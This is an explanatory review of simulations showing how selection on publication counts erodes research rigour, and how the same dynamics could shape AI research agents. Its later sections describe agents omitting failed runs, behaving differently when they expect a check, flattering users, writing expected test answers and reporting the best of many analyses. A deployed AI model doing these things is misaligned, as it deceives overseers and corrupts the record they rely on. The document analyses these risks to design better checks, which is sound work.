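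The result changes if students cannot repeat their supervisor's success. Someone who documents newts can train students to do the same, but a student of Einstein may be just as bold and discover nothing. O'Connor therefore varied the probability that a risk-taker's student inherits the supervisor's success rate instead of drawing a new one. When that probability was low, conservative labs tended to take over. Raising the rewards for risky work may then do little, because students of successful risk-takers inherit the taste for risk without the success.

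These results don't directly show whether published findings are true, because the model has no false positives. Stewart and Plotkin also assume that labs inherit effort and that effort alone determines the quality of their hypotheses, so a careful supervisor's students choose hypotheses as well as the supervisor did. If choosing well depends on a talent that students can't learn, high effort will benefit them less and selection will do less to maintain it.

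O'Connor also mentions a model by Holman and Bruner in which companies fund labs whose methods happen to favor the companies' interests. Those methods become more common because the money goes to labs that already use them. Whether rigorous or careless work spreads in a model of this kind depends on who decides which labs succeed.

### Psychology since the replication crisis

Psychology offers a partial test of these models. From about 2012, psychologists called for larger samples, stricter statistics and preregistration because many well-known findings had failed to replicate. Similar calls had little effect in the half-century after Cohen's 1962 paper on statistical power. If selection for output still outweighed the new calls for reform, samples should have stayed small.

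Sample sizes in psychology have grown. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time*, a preprint covering 3,176 studies in six journals, reports median sample sizes of 40 in 1995, 56.5 in 2006 and 122.5 in 2019. In *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, Böschen (2023) used software to extract data from 57,909 articles in 12 journals. The median estimated sample size rose from 105 in articles published up to 2015 to 190 in later ones. Part of the growth may be due to online platforms, which let researchers recruit many participants cheaply. Some of it, including the rise from 1995 to 2006, also came before the replication crisis.

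Statistical power has also risen. *Are most published research findings false?* (Schneck, 2023) analyzed 487,996 test results from 35,515 papers published in journals of the American Psychological Association from 1975 to 2017. Average power to detect a medium effect (half a standard deviation) was 59.3% over the whole period, but it rose after 2010 and reached 68.3% in 2017. For small effects, it averaged 23.3%, close to the 24% in Smaldino and McElreath's reviews, and reached 30.9% in 2017. The upward trend appeared in every subfield.

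These percentages depend on the assumed effect size. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* cites work by Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos, who examined 200 meta-analyses covering nearly 8,000 papers. They estimated median power in psychology at about 36% and judged 8% of studies adequately powered. The rise in power in Schneck's data is therefore better evidence than its level, which even in 2017 was below the recommended 80% for medium effects.

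Larger samples do not stop researchers from hiding null results or trying several analyses. To look for such selective reporting, Schneck compared p-values just below 0.05 with those just above it. Without selective reporting, the two narrow bands should contain about equally many results, but 61% fell on the significant side. Researchers could have produced this imbalance either by leaving about 37% of nonsignificant results unpublished or by making about 8% of results significant through flexible analysis. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The imbalance declined only slightly in recent years, and the decline was unstable.

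Schneck's estimates are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. If half of the tested hypotheses were true, the estimated power and selective reporting would make about 38% to 43% of results significant, but 73% of those in the papers were. Schneck concludes that false discovery rates from under 1% to nearly 90% could fit the data. Böschen's articles show no clear change in reporting either. The median share of significant p-values per article stayed at 69%, and corrections for multiple testing became less common. A constant share could still hide some progress, because higher power raises the share of significant results and honest reporting of null results lowers it.

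The largest recent study, Bogdan's *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), examined 240,355 papers published from 2004 to 2024 and found that p-values had become stronger in every subdiscipline. Critics call p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 "fragile" because such findings have replicated less often. The fragile share of significant results fell from about 32% to about 26%, according to *More on power and 'fragile' p-values* (freerangestats.info, 2025), a statistics blog post that expresses doubt about how much this reveals.

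The doubt is reasonable, because the expected share of significant p-values that are fragile depends on the studies, as an earlier post, freerangestats.info's *Power and 'fragile' p-values* (2025), points out. Suppose every study has a power of 0.8 and nobody manipulates the analysis. By the usual approximation, 26% of significant p-values will be fragile if all the hypotheses are true, 29% if half are, and 46% if a tenth are. The share can therefore fall because of larger samples, stricter analysis or safer hypotheses. Bogdan's figures are good evidence that typical results have become statistically stronger, but we can't infer a false discovery rate from them.

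Preregistration should reduce flexible analysis more directly. In 2024, about 40% of empirical articles in six leading psychology journals included a preregistration, according to *A Methodological Metamorphosis*. Bogdan cautions in *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* (Association for Psychological Science) that some preregistrations never become public and that many open-science practices are spreading slowly.

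The measurements rule out a continuing decline in sample size and power. They are consistent with a partial recovery, though the evidence that selective reporting has decreased is much weaker. None of these studies measured how many of the tested hypotheses were true, so they do not confirm Stewart and Plotkin's model, in which science improves because researchers choose better hypotheses. The speed of the change also suggests a cause outside both models. Sample sizes roughly doubled within about a decade, much less than one academic career, so many working psychologists probably changed their own methods rather than being replaced by better-trained successors.

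The rewards have also changed, whereas both models hold them fixed. Before the crisis, papers in top journals tended to report weaker p-values than papers elsewhere. Bogdan finds that this pattern has since reversed, and that the citation advantage of papers with strong results has grown. However, researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to publish the weakest p-values. If those universities train a large share of future professors, hiring could continue to favor weaker studies. Based on the language in the papers, Bogdan attributes about two-thirds of this association to a preference for laborious, expensive and subtle topics, on which even careful researchers tend to get weaker results.

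## Reforms tested in the models: replication penalties, funding lotteries, open science and audits

The most direct remedy for selection on publication counts would be to stop hiring and promoting researchers by counting their papers. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, expect that change to come slowly and ask what journals and funders could do sooner. In their model and several others, the most productive labs still train the next generation, but another step of the process changes. Each reform depends on someone being able to judge research by more than the number of papers.

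| Reform | What it changes | What someone must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for failed replications | How many points a finding is worth | Whether a repeated study agrees with the original |
| Grants for the most rigorous labs | Which labs can afford to run studies | Which applicant has the lowest false-positive rate |
| Lottery with a rigor threshold | Which labs can afford to run studies | Whether an applicant's false-positive rate is above a limit |
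| Publication of negative results | Which results earn credit | Whether a study is sound, whatever its result |
| Better peer review | Which results get into print | Whether a particular result is wrong |
| Random audits | The effort that labs pass on to new labs | How often a lab has been wrong across all its work |

### Penalties for failed replications

When Smaldino and McElreath added replication to their 2016 simulation, they made the conditions very favorable to it. Some of each lab's investigations repeated a finding picked at random from the published literature. Journals accepted every replication, whatever its result, and each one earned the lab that ran it half a point, compared with one point for a new finding. The lab that first reported a repeated finding gained a tenth of a point if it held up and lost 100 points if it failed. That penalty is more than even a lab with minimum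 effort earns from new findings in an average lifetime.

In one set of runs, labs initially devoted 1% of their investigations to replication, in line with estimates for psychology, and both this rate and effort could evolve. The replication rate rose to about 8%, while effort fell to the minimum. In other runs, the replication rate stayed fixed at 25% or 50%. Effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum.

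To find out why such a large penalty did not protect careful labs, Smaldino and McElreath built a simpler simulation in which no lab closed or reproduced. Half the labs were careful, with an effort of 75, and half were careless, with an effort of 15. The labs did only new research for ten steps, then also replicated findings for 100 steps. With enough replication, the careful labs had the higher average payoff. But the labs with the highest payoffs were careless ones that had published a lot and by luck had avoided a failed replication.

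A calculation from the model's equations shows how this can happen. Suppose careful labs try to replicate one paper in twenty, which is about the rate if labs devoted 1% of their investigations to replication.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Papers over 100 steps | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Chance that a replication attempt fails | 47% | 72% |
| Average points after penalties | −11 | −52 |
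| Chance of having no failed replication | 83% | 49% |

The careful lab does much better on average. But the 2016 program copies the best of ten randomly chosen labs, and if five of the ten are careless, at least one of those five will probably have avoided a penalty. That lab will have about 20 points, while the best careful lab will have around 10. Under these assumptions, the program copies a careless lab more than nine times out of ten. The other careless labs' heavy losses make no difference, just as failed risk-takers made little difference in O'Connor's model. A development loop that keeps only the best-scoring of many agents selects in the same way.

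The penalty also hurts careful labs. Nearly half of the attempts to replicate their findings fail, because 36% of those findings are false and a replication with a power of 0.8 misses a fifth of the true ones. Smaldino and McElreath advise against harsh penalties for this reason. They add that some fields, such as those relying on large clinical samples or historical data, can hardly replicate their findings.

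Luck cannot explain the runs in which half of all investigations were replications, because each new finding in the simpler simulation would then face about five replication attempts, and hardly any careless lab would escape. Smaldino and McElreath accept that nobody could get away with careless work if other labs replicated every study several times, but they consider that much replication implausible.

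The age of the findings that labs replicated more likely explains those runs. The program keeps the million most recent papers available for replication. When half of all investigations are replications, the labs at first publish about 35 papers per step, so a million papers cover more than 28,000 steps, or nearly 300 average lab lifetimes. Once the literature has grown to that size, well under 1% of it comes from labs that are still open. If labs choose evenly among these papers, the 100-point penalty will nearly always fall on a lab that has closed and can no longer be copied. Smaldino and McElreath cite a figure that 90% of replications in psychology target work less than ten years old. Their runs are therefore weak evidence against replicating the recent work of active labs.

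Rewarding average performance would not be enough either. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, labs copy others according to average payoff, and replication alone did not sustain high effort.

### A coding error in the replication runs

Kohrt and colleagues looked at the original code only after their own version of the simulation worked. They reproduced the runs with fixed replication rates and the comparison of careful and careless labs, but not the run in which the replication rate evolved. In their version, the replication rate climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell. Effort still declined, and the false-positive rate still rose to 0.67.

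An error in the original code explained the difference. Each lab inherited its own replication rate, but the program always used the starting rate of 1% when a lab chose what to investigate. The labs therefore spent 1% of their investigations on replication throughout, and the reported rise in the inherited rate to 8% had no effect on their payoffs. The inherited rate rose through random changes because it started close to its lower limit of zero and had much more room to rise than to fall.

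The payoffs explain why the corrected rate rose so far. At an effort of 75, investigating a new hypothesis produces a paper only 12.5% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.125 points. A replication always earns 0.5 points. Before penalties and bonuses, new research earns more on average than replication only when the false-positive rate exceeds about 0.47, which happens at an effort below 3.6.

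A lab that only replicates has no reason to be careful, because it gets half a point whatever it finds. Cutting its effort from 75 to 1 raises its reward from 0.31 to 0.5 points per step because it works faster. Kohrt and colleagues conclude that effort fell at first because selection favored careless replications. The original article had said that effort fell despite more replication. Careless replications are also poor checks, since a lab with minimum effort will confirm two-thirds of the false findings it tests. Rewarding replications therefore creates a second kind of output that labs can produce carelessly, unless someone checks the replications too.

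The correction does not change the original conclusion, because effort reached the minimum in both versions. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error, and they argue that rebuilding a simulation from its description deserves credit as research.

### Who receives the grants

Unlike the 2016 model, the 2019 model by Smaldino and colleagues includes research budgets, which limit how many studies a lab can run. Each lab has a single trait, its false-positive rate, which starts at 0.05. Statistical power stays at 0.8, and one in ten hypotheses is true. Rigor does not slow a lab down, a simplification that probably makes the reforms look more effective.

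A new lab has enough money for ten studies and can run at most one per step. At each step, ten randomly chosen labs apply for a grant, and one of them receives enough for another 10, 35, 60 or 85 studies, depending on the run. Labs close and reproduce as in the 2016 model. A new lab's false-positive rate differs from its parent's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01.

When each grant went to the applicant with the most papers, false discoveries increased rapidly. Awarding grants at random slowed the increase, but the long-run result was no better. A lottery treats careful and careless labs alike, so it can't offset hiring that favors the careless ones. With no other reform, selection pushes the false-positive rate toward 1. Under the model's rules, 92% of published results would be false at that limit, compared with 36% at the start.

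Giving each grant to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate worked well as long as grants were small. It also reduced the number of papers. A lab that never got a false positive would publish 8 papers per 100 studies, whereas one that called every false hypothesis true would publish 98. Smaldino and colleagues leave open whether a smaller literature would be good or bad for science.

With large grants, even this rule could fail to stop the decline. The program awards one grant and closes one lab at each step, so labs receive one grant each on average. If a grant pays for ten studies, a lab needs several grants to stay active for its 100 steps, and must beat its rivals on rigor each time. A grant for 85 studies lasts most of a career, and further grants add little because the lab can't run more than one study per step. A careless lab that wins once, against weak competition, can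 publish more than a rigorous lab that wins repeatedly.

### Publishing negative results and improving peer review

In the same model, journals always accept positive results unless a reviewer catches an error. They publish negative results at a rate *p*, which can also stand for how much credit a negative result earns compared with a positive one. Reviewers block wrong results, whether false positives or false negatives, with probability *r*. A lab with power *W* and false-positive rate *α*, in a field with base rate *b*, then has an expected output of

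papers per study = *bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *α*)*p* + *b*(1 − *W*)*p*(1 − *r*).

The four terms stand for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Only the second and third depend on *α*, and raising *α* changes the total at a rate of

(1 − *b*)(1 − *r* − *p*).

This is positive, and careless labs publish more per study, as long as *p* + *r* is below 1. If journals publish no negative results, reviewers have to catch every error to remove the advantage. If reviewers catch no errors, negative results have to count as much as positive ones. Publishing half of the negative results and catching half of the errors would also be enough. When the sum is exactly 1, careful and careless labs publish equally and the false-positive rate drifts, and when it is above 1, selection favors rigor.

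The simulations fit this rule. When funders gave grants to the most productive labs or at random, publishing negative results helped only if journals published them nearly as often as positive ones. Better peer review helped only if it was nearly perfect. Together, the two reforms worked at lower but still high levels. If rigor took time, as it does in the 2016 model, even equal credit for negative results would not be enough.

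*Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* notes that two earlier models without selection reached contradictory conclusions about whether publishing negative results improves the quality of science. Its own model, which also leaves out selection, supports publishing them, but it assumes that later research eventually exposes every false positive. The 2019 model shows that negative results also affect which labs survive, an effect missing from the other models.

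### A better literature from careless labs

Peer review can improve the published literature without making labs more careful. Suppose journals publish no negative results and reviewers catch 95% of errors. Careless labs still have a small advantage, so selection still pushes the false-positive rate toward 1. At a rate of 1, 100 studies produce 8 true findings and 90 false ones, of which 4.5 get past the reviewers. The literature is then 36% false, the same share as if every lab had a false-positive rate of 0.05 and nobody reviewed anything.

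In most of their simulations, Smaldino and colleagues found that the literature improved much more than the labs did. Better reviewing and the publication of negative results filtered or diluted the errors, but hiring still rewarded output. They warn that such a field is fragile. If journals in the example above stopped reviewing, the share of false papers would rise from 36% to 92%, and it might take many generations of labs to restore good methods. They also doubt that reviewing could become so accurate, since the reviewers would come from the same careless labs.

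### A lottery with a threshold

When grants in the model were small, the false discovery rate stayed much lower even when funders gave only a small share of them to the most rigorous applicants and awarded the rest at random. Smaldino and colleagues suggest that reserving about 20% of funding for the most rigorous labs could be enough to benefit science.

They also tested a lottery that excludes labs whose false-positive rate is above a limit. This is closer to real proposals, most of which require applications to meet a minimum standard. Even a loose limit, which excluded only labs with a false-positive rate of 30% or more, reduced the false discovery rate by 60% in many cases, compared with a lottery open to everyone.

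That figure seems to depend heavily on the other reforms. The table below gives the share of published results that are false, calculated from the model's rules. The calculation assumes that selection pushes labs to the highest false-positive rate the funding rule allows, which is 1 in an open lottery and 0.3 in a restricted one. As in the simulations of these lotteries, journals publish negative results at the same rate as reviewers catch errors.

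| Publication rate for negative results, and share of errors caught | Open lottery | Lottery with a limit of 0.3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 77% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 52% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 33% | 62% |

Neither reform has much effect alone. With the limit, labs are careful enough to produce many correct negative results, but readers benefit only if journals publish them. With larger grants, the restricted lottery depended even more on support from journals and reviewers.

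The simulated funder knows every lab's false-positive rate, but a real funder would have to rely on outward signs of rigor. Smaldino and colleagues propose preregistration, registered reports (which journals review and accept before the results are in), a strong theoretical basis, and commitments to share data and code. Labs in the model cannot fake their false-positive rate, but real labs could adopt these practices superficially. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that if funders reward the signs without the substance, the signs will become as unreliable as publication counts. A lenient limit would at least require less precise judgments than ranking the best labs.

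### Open data

Smaldino and colleagues model open data only as a higher *r*, because they assume that reviewers who can see the data, analysis scripts and code will catch more errors. By the rule above, a journal that published 20% of negative results would need reviewers to catch 80% of errors before careless labs lost their advantage. Smaldino and colleagues did not estimate how much open data would raise *r*, so we can't tell from the simulations whether it would bring reviewers anywhere near that level.

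Open data might also have effects that the model omits. For example, other researchers could find mistakes after publication, and the prospect of being checked might make labs more careful. But Smaldino and colleagues caution that even journals that require data and code can't guarantee that anyone can reproduce an analysis with them.

The journal reissued the article in August 2019, a month after it first appeared, because journal staff had changed the wording without approval from Smaldino and colleagues. According to the correction notice, the edits subtly shifted the meaning and emphasis. The notice lists no changes to the model or its results.

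### Random audits

Tax authorities can't examine every return, so they audit some at random. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, tested whether the same approach could protect research quality. They rebuilt the 2016 simulation, with labs starting at an effort of 75, and added an auditor who visits one randomly chosen lab at regular intervals. A lab is eligible only if it has at least 50 papers and has not been audited before.

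The auditor knows the lab's true false-positive rate, and closes the lab if that rate is in the worst third and above 0.05. Audited labs raise their effort by 5 points. The lab that trained them and the labs they have trained do the same, because the model assumes that related labs stay in touch and worry about being audited next. New labs then inherit the higher effort. The audits leave the reward for publications unchanged, but they keep adding effort that selection would otherwise remove.

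Barnett and colleagues ran each version 500 times for 800,000 steps, and counted the runs in which effort did not collapse to the minimum.

| Interval between audits | Share of papers audited | Runs without a collapse | Cost per published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0.2% | $0 |
| 150 steps | 0.59% | 18% | $52 |
| 75 steps | 1.35% | 71% | $118 |
| 50 steps | 1.94% | 95% | $169 |

One lab closes at each step on average, so an audit every 50 steps reaches about one lab in 50. Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing at this rate would cost $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which led to an estimated 94,000 papers in 2013.

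The $15.9 million estimate doesn't match its stated assumptions, which are that an auditor earns $105,000 a year and can check ten papers a month. At that rate, each audit would cost about $875, and auditing the 1,824 papers would cost about $1.6 million. The $15.9 million estimate works out to about $8,700 per paper, which is roughly an auditor's salary for a full month. Both totals leave out the cost of setting up and running an audit system.

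Barnett and colleagues also varied the version with an audit every 75 steps to find out what made it work.

| Change to the simulation | Runs without a collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Auditors never close a lab | 90% |
| Labs raise their effort by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
| Labs raise their effort by 10 points | 9% |
| Labs do not raise their effort | 0.4% |
| Only related labs raise their effort | 43% |
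| Only audited labs raise their effort | 5% |
| Labs are eligible after 25 papers | 40% |
| Auditors' counts of false positives contain errors of up to about 20% | 76% |
| Labs start with an effort of 50 or 10 | 0% |

Closing bad labs contributed nothing to the benefit, which came from labs that became more careful. Barnett and colleagues write at one point that the improvement in the audited labs mattered most, but their figures and abstract indicate that the improvement in the related labs mattered more.

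Small improvements worked better than large ones because they reduced a lab's output less. According to the model's equations, a lab that raises its effort from 75 to 85 publishes about 6% fewer papers, roughly ten times the loss from raising it by one point. The larger drop makes the lab more likely to lose out to its rivals, and if it does, its higher effort disappears with it.

The number of audits a real field would need is much less certain than these percentages suggest. In the simulation, inherited changes are rare and small, so standards fall very slowly, while a single audit moves several labs by 5 points at once. If standards in a real field fell faster, the same number of audits might not be enough.

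The result also depends on labs becoming more careful after an audit. In the simulation they do so even if auditors never close a lab. Barnett and colleagues think real labs might need a serious threat, though damage to a lab's reputation could be enough.

No auditor could know a lab's true false-positive rate, so another simulation had auditors look for visible mistakes, such as outcome switching, in which researchers report a different outcome from the one they planned to measure. A project that checked 67 recent trials in leading medical journals found outcome switching in 58. In the simulation, a quarter of the papers with a false positive contained a mistake that an auditor could see. With an audit every 200 steps and smaller increases in effort, 53% of runs avoided a collapse. False positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers on average, but the results varied so much between runs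 that the two 95% intervals overlapped.

These "papers" must include negative results, because even for labs making the maximum effort, about 30 in every 100 positive findings would be false. The fall to 12.3 comes from the search for mistakes, not from the runs in which auditors checked 1.94% of papers, although the abstract gives the two results close together.

*Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a feasibility study, points out that any laboratory can claim to randomize and blind its experiments. The claim is useful to others only if they can verify it, so auditors would need access to a lab's records as well as its papers. Barnett and colleagues would let auditors ask for more information, including the status of funded projects that never led to a publication. They would not have auditors repeat experiments, because that would take too long.

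Audits preserved high standards in the simulation but could not restore them. Every run that started with an effort of 50 or less collapsed, and Barnett and colleagues concede that real fields may already be at that level. If so, those fields would need far more audits, at a higher cost. Barnett and colleagues propose a trial with five to ten randomly chosen labs to see how researchers react and what auditors can judge.

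## What varies, what is kept and what is inherited when research agents are developed

Auditing university labs takes a budget and the labs' cooperation. The developers of a research agent can already read its logs, rerun its experiments and discard any version they distrust, so they are better placed than funders or journals to select for rigor. But they can do so only if the score they use to choose between versions reflects rigor. If it doesn't, the selection for poor methods described in the 2016 model can start wherever Darwin's three conditions hold, and in the development of research agents they can hold at four levels.

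| Level | What varies | Who or what selects | Typical score | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments within a run | Analyses, code changes, hypotheses | The agent, or a search program around it | Test result, p-value, judge's rating | The chosen code or result, if later attempts build on it |
| Scaffold versions | Prompts, tools, memory, control code | A developer or an automated loop | Benchmark result | All text and code that nobody edits |
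| Training runs and checkpoints | Sampled answers, saved models, whole runs | The training algorithm, then developers | Reward, evaluation results | The model's parameters |
| Competing products | Agents from different companies | Customers | Sales, public rankings | The model and scaffold behind the next release, and ideas that rivals copy |

### Experiments within a run

An agent can try dozens of analyses in the time a graduate student needs for one. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey and opposite goals. The first agent was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the second to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods, but they could choose which participants to include, how to weight them and what to adjust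 for. The first agent found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (*p* = 0.0006). The second found that they were 0.005 points higher for the same increase (*p* = 0.855).

These results conflict less than they seem to. Converted to the second agent's units, the first agent's estimate is −0.0045, which is inside the second's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first one found. Fa and Culjak also told each agent what to find, so their demonstration shows how much defensible choices can change a result, but not what an agent would do without such instructions.

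An agent with no preferred answer can exploit the same flexibility by running many analyses and reporting the one with the lowest p-value. If it tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one gives *p* < 0.05 is 64%. Analyses of the same data aren't fully independent, so the real chance would be lower. The AI Scientist, which a later section covers, raises a similar problem when it chooses experiments by their test scores.

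Picking the best of 20 analyses is selection without heredity, because nothing descends from the winner. Heredity begins when later attempts build on earlier ones. In *HypoEvolve* (2026), language-model agents score hypotheses themselves, then combine and alter the highest-scoring ones to produce the next generation. However, rising scores over the generations don't prove that inheritance helped. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) compares such evolution with matched sampling in two kinds of task, and reports that in equation discovery, evolution did worse than selecting among sets of proposals.

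### Scaffold versions

Developers can improve an agent by retraining its model or by changing its scaffold. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe retraining as slower but more stable, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. Inheritance is easiest to see in the scaffold, though a new version can carry over lines whose effects nobody has noticed.

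Memory makes the inheritance partly Lamarckian, because an agent's copies can inherit what it learned. If an agent saves a note that reviewers prefer short methods sections, every copy made with that memory has the note too. In a press release, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary names the inheritance of acquired traits as one difference between living things and "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution.

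A person, a program or both may do the selecting. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand. In a modern loop, a benchmark can replace that user. It is much faster, but it applies only the criteria its designers built into it.

### Training as selection on behavior

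In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that highly rewarded kinds of attempt become more likely. Training preserves tendencies, such as checking a result twice or leaving out a failed run, rather than whole attempts. Developers also select in the ordinary sense when they compare checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) or whole training runs and continue from the best.

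In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a theory of this process called the behavioral selection model. It holds that the "cognitive patterns" driving a model's behavior are more likely to still have influence once the model is in use if they lead to well-rewarded actions during training. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that very different motives can produce the same rewarded behavior. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A "schemer" wants that influence as a means to some long-term goal. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers into a program.

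For a research agent, the difference would matter once the tasks or the checks change. Suppose training has rewarded an agent for omitting failed runs from its reports. If the omission is a narrow habit, it may continue even when nobody scores the report. If the agent instead wants reward, it might include failed runs when it expects a check and omit them otherwise. An audit could then detect the omissions in the first case but miss them in the second.

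The post acknowledges two large gaps in the model. It leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might be the most important cause, and it ignores cultural processes among AI systems that communicate and remember. Both gaps concern motives, but a habit spreads, whatever the motive behind it, if training rewards the behavior and the parameters retain it.

### Competing products

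Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that markets can also meet Darwin's conditions. Products differ, most descend from earlier products, and customers decide which lines continue. Companies also borrow from their rivals, much as research methods spread between labs that share no students, so a product can descend from several lines.

Customers favor rigor only if they can recognize it. A company that buys an agent to write software will soon find out whether the software works, but one that buys literature reviews or market analyses may have to judge them mostly by price, speed and how convincing they sound. Selection among products is probably the slowest of the four kinds, but it influences the others because developers tend to choose benchmarks they believe customers care about.

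### The best of 100 variants

A calculation can show what selection on an imperfect score does to the winner. Suppose a developer compares 100 variants of an agent, and each variant's score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + score-inflating habit + luck.

The habit might be describing weak results in confident language. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant scores about 4.3 on average. Since the parts vary equally, each contributes about 1.45 of that.

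If the developer runs the winner again, its expected score will fall to 2.9, because its expected luck will be average. The drop shows that the first score was partly luck, but the habit still inflates the new score by 1.45. Before any further edits, the winner's descendants will also average 2.9, because they inherit both its quality and its habit. A developer who has rerun the winner may conclude that the remaining gain is real, although only half of it is quality.

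Animal and plant breeders use the same arithmetic. The breeder's equation is

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is how far the selected parents are above the average, *R* is how far their offspring are above it, and *h*² is the heritability, the share of the variation that passes to offspring. In this example *h*² is 2/3, so *R* is 2/3 × 4.3, or 2.9. The equation predicts how much the score will rise, whether the inherited part is quality or habit. If each new generation varies as much as the first, every round of selection adds another 1.45 of each.

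Changing the assumptions changes how much of the winner's score is quality.

| Assumption | Winner's score | From quality | From the habit | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts independent, variance 1 | 4.3 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Same, but each variant's score is the average of four runs | 3.8 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Habit has a standard deviation of 2 | 6.1 | 1.02 | 4.09 | 1.02 |
| Habit has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality | 4.3 | −0.72 | 3.62 | 1.45 |

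A developer who averages several runs finds better agents but also selects more strongly for the habit. To detect the habit, the developer needs a test that confident language can't influence. Quality falls only in the last row, where variants with more of the habit tend to be worse at research. The winner there has the same score as the winner in the first row, but its true quality is below average. An imperfect score therefore makes agents less rigorous only if whatever raises the score also reduces rigor, as it does in the 2016 model.

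### An experiment with three selection rules

In evolutionary biology, correlated traits are characteristics that change together under selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced such a change in language-model agents. Each population had 20 agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions given before each task). In each of 25 rounds, all the agents solved the same arithmetic problem, involving multiplying five-digit numbers without a calculator.

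Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. Under these rules, an average agent at first lost about 210 units per round in either market. Agents that went bankrupt left the population. To replace each one, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest average profit, and the same language model rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent. A third, neutral version had no payments, and the program removed two agents and chose parents at random.

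| Selection rule | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| None (neutral) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The figures are averages of ten runs. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was told about the payments, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have planned these results. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed although no rule penalized accuracy. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, and the correlation between token use and accuracy across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator", while late prompts in the other market told agents to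 double-check their calculations.

The neutral runs make the result more persuasive. Their accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting model tends to add instructions to work carefully. If so, the charge for tokens reversed a drift toward accuracy, and the same drift may explain part of the rise to 94% in the other market. In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the neutral runs.

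Pilgrim and colleagues tested agents on multiplication rather than research, used a single model, and adjusted some settings in a pilot. Their token market also paid for any answer, right or wrong, which a customer would do only if checking were impossible or not worth the trouble. Customers who do check would probably stop paying for agents that are wrong nine times out of ten. Still, the experiment shows each step of the argument in language-model agents, and the neutral runs separate the effects of selection from those of the editor's own tendencies.

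No published experiment seems to have varied the selection rule over generations of research agents and measured their rigor. *HypoEvolve* compares different rules for choosing parents, but the parents are hypotheses, and the agents' prompts stay fixed. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied publication and funding rules in simulations with more than 40,000 language-model researchers. When they doubled the number of papers allowed per project in worlds with only university researchers, accepted papers rose by 63% to 69%. With a fixed number of grants, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%. These researchers submit real papers from an archive instead of writing their own, so research methods cannot get worse in the simulation.

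### Four stand-ins for scientific quality

Developers can't select directly for good science because no program measures it. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) sorts the substitutes developers use into four families.

| Stand-in | What can go wrong even when the score is good |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task | The study finished on schedule but made an invalid comparison |
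| The required files exist | The files are complete but don't support the study's broader claim |
| The software passes its tests | The code computes the right metric on the wrong part of the data |
| A language model approves the output | The agent controls the write-up and can leave out what matters |

None of the four necessarily depends on whether the agent carried out the study that someone approved. Waks and Glocker propose a "study contract" to fill this gap. Before the work starts, a person approves the question, the data, the comparisons, the metrics and the full list of planned runs, along with rules for which changes the agent may make on its own. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24, because a judge who sees only the 20 may find nothing wrong.

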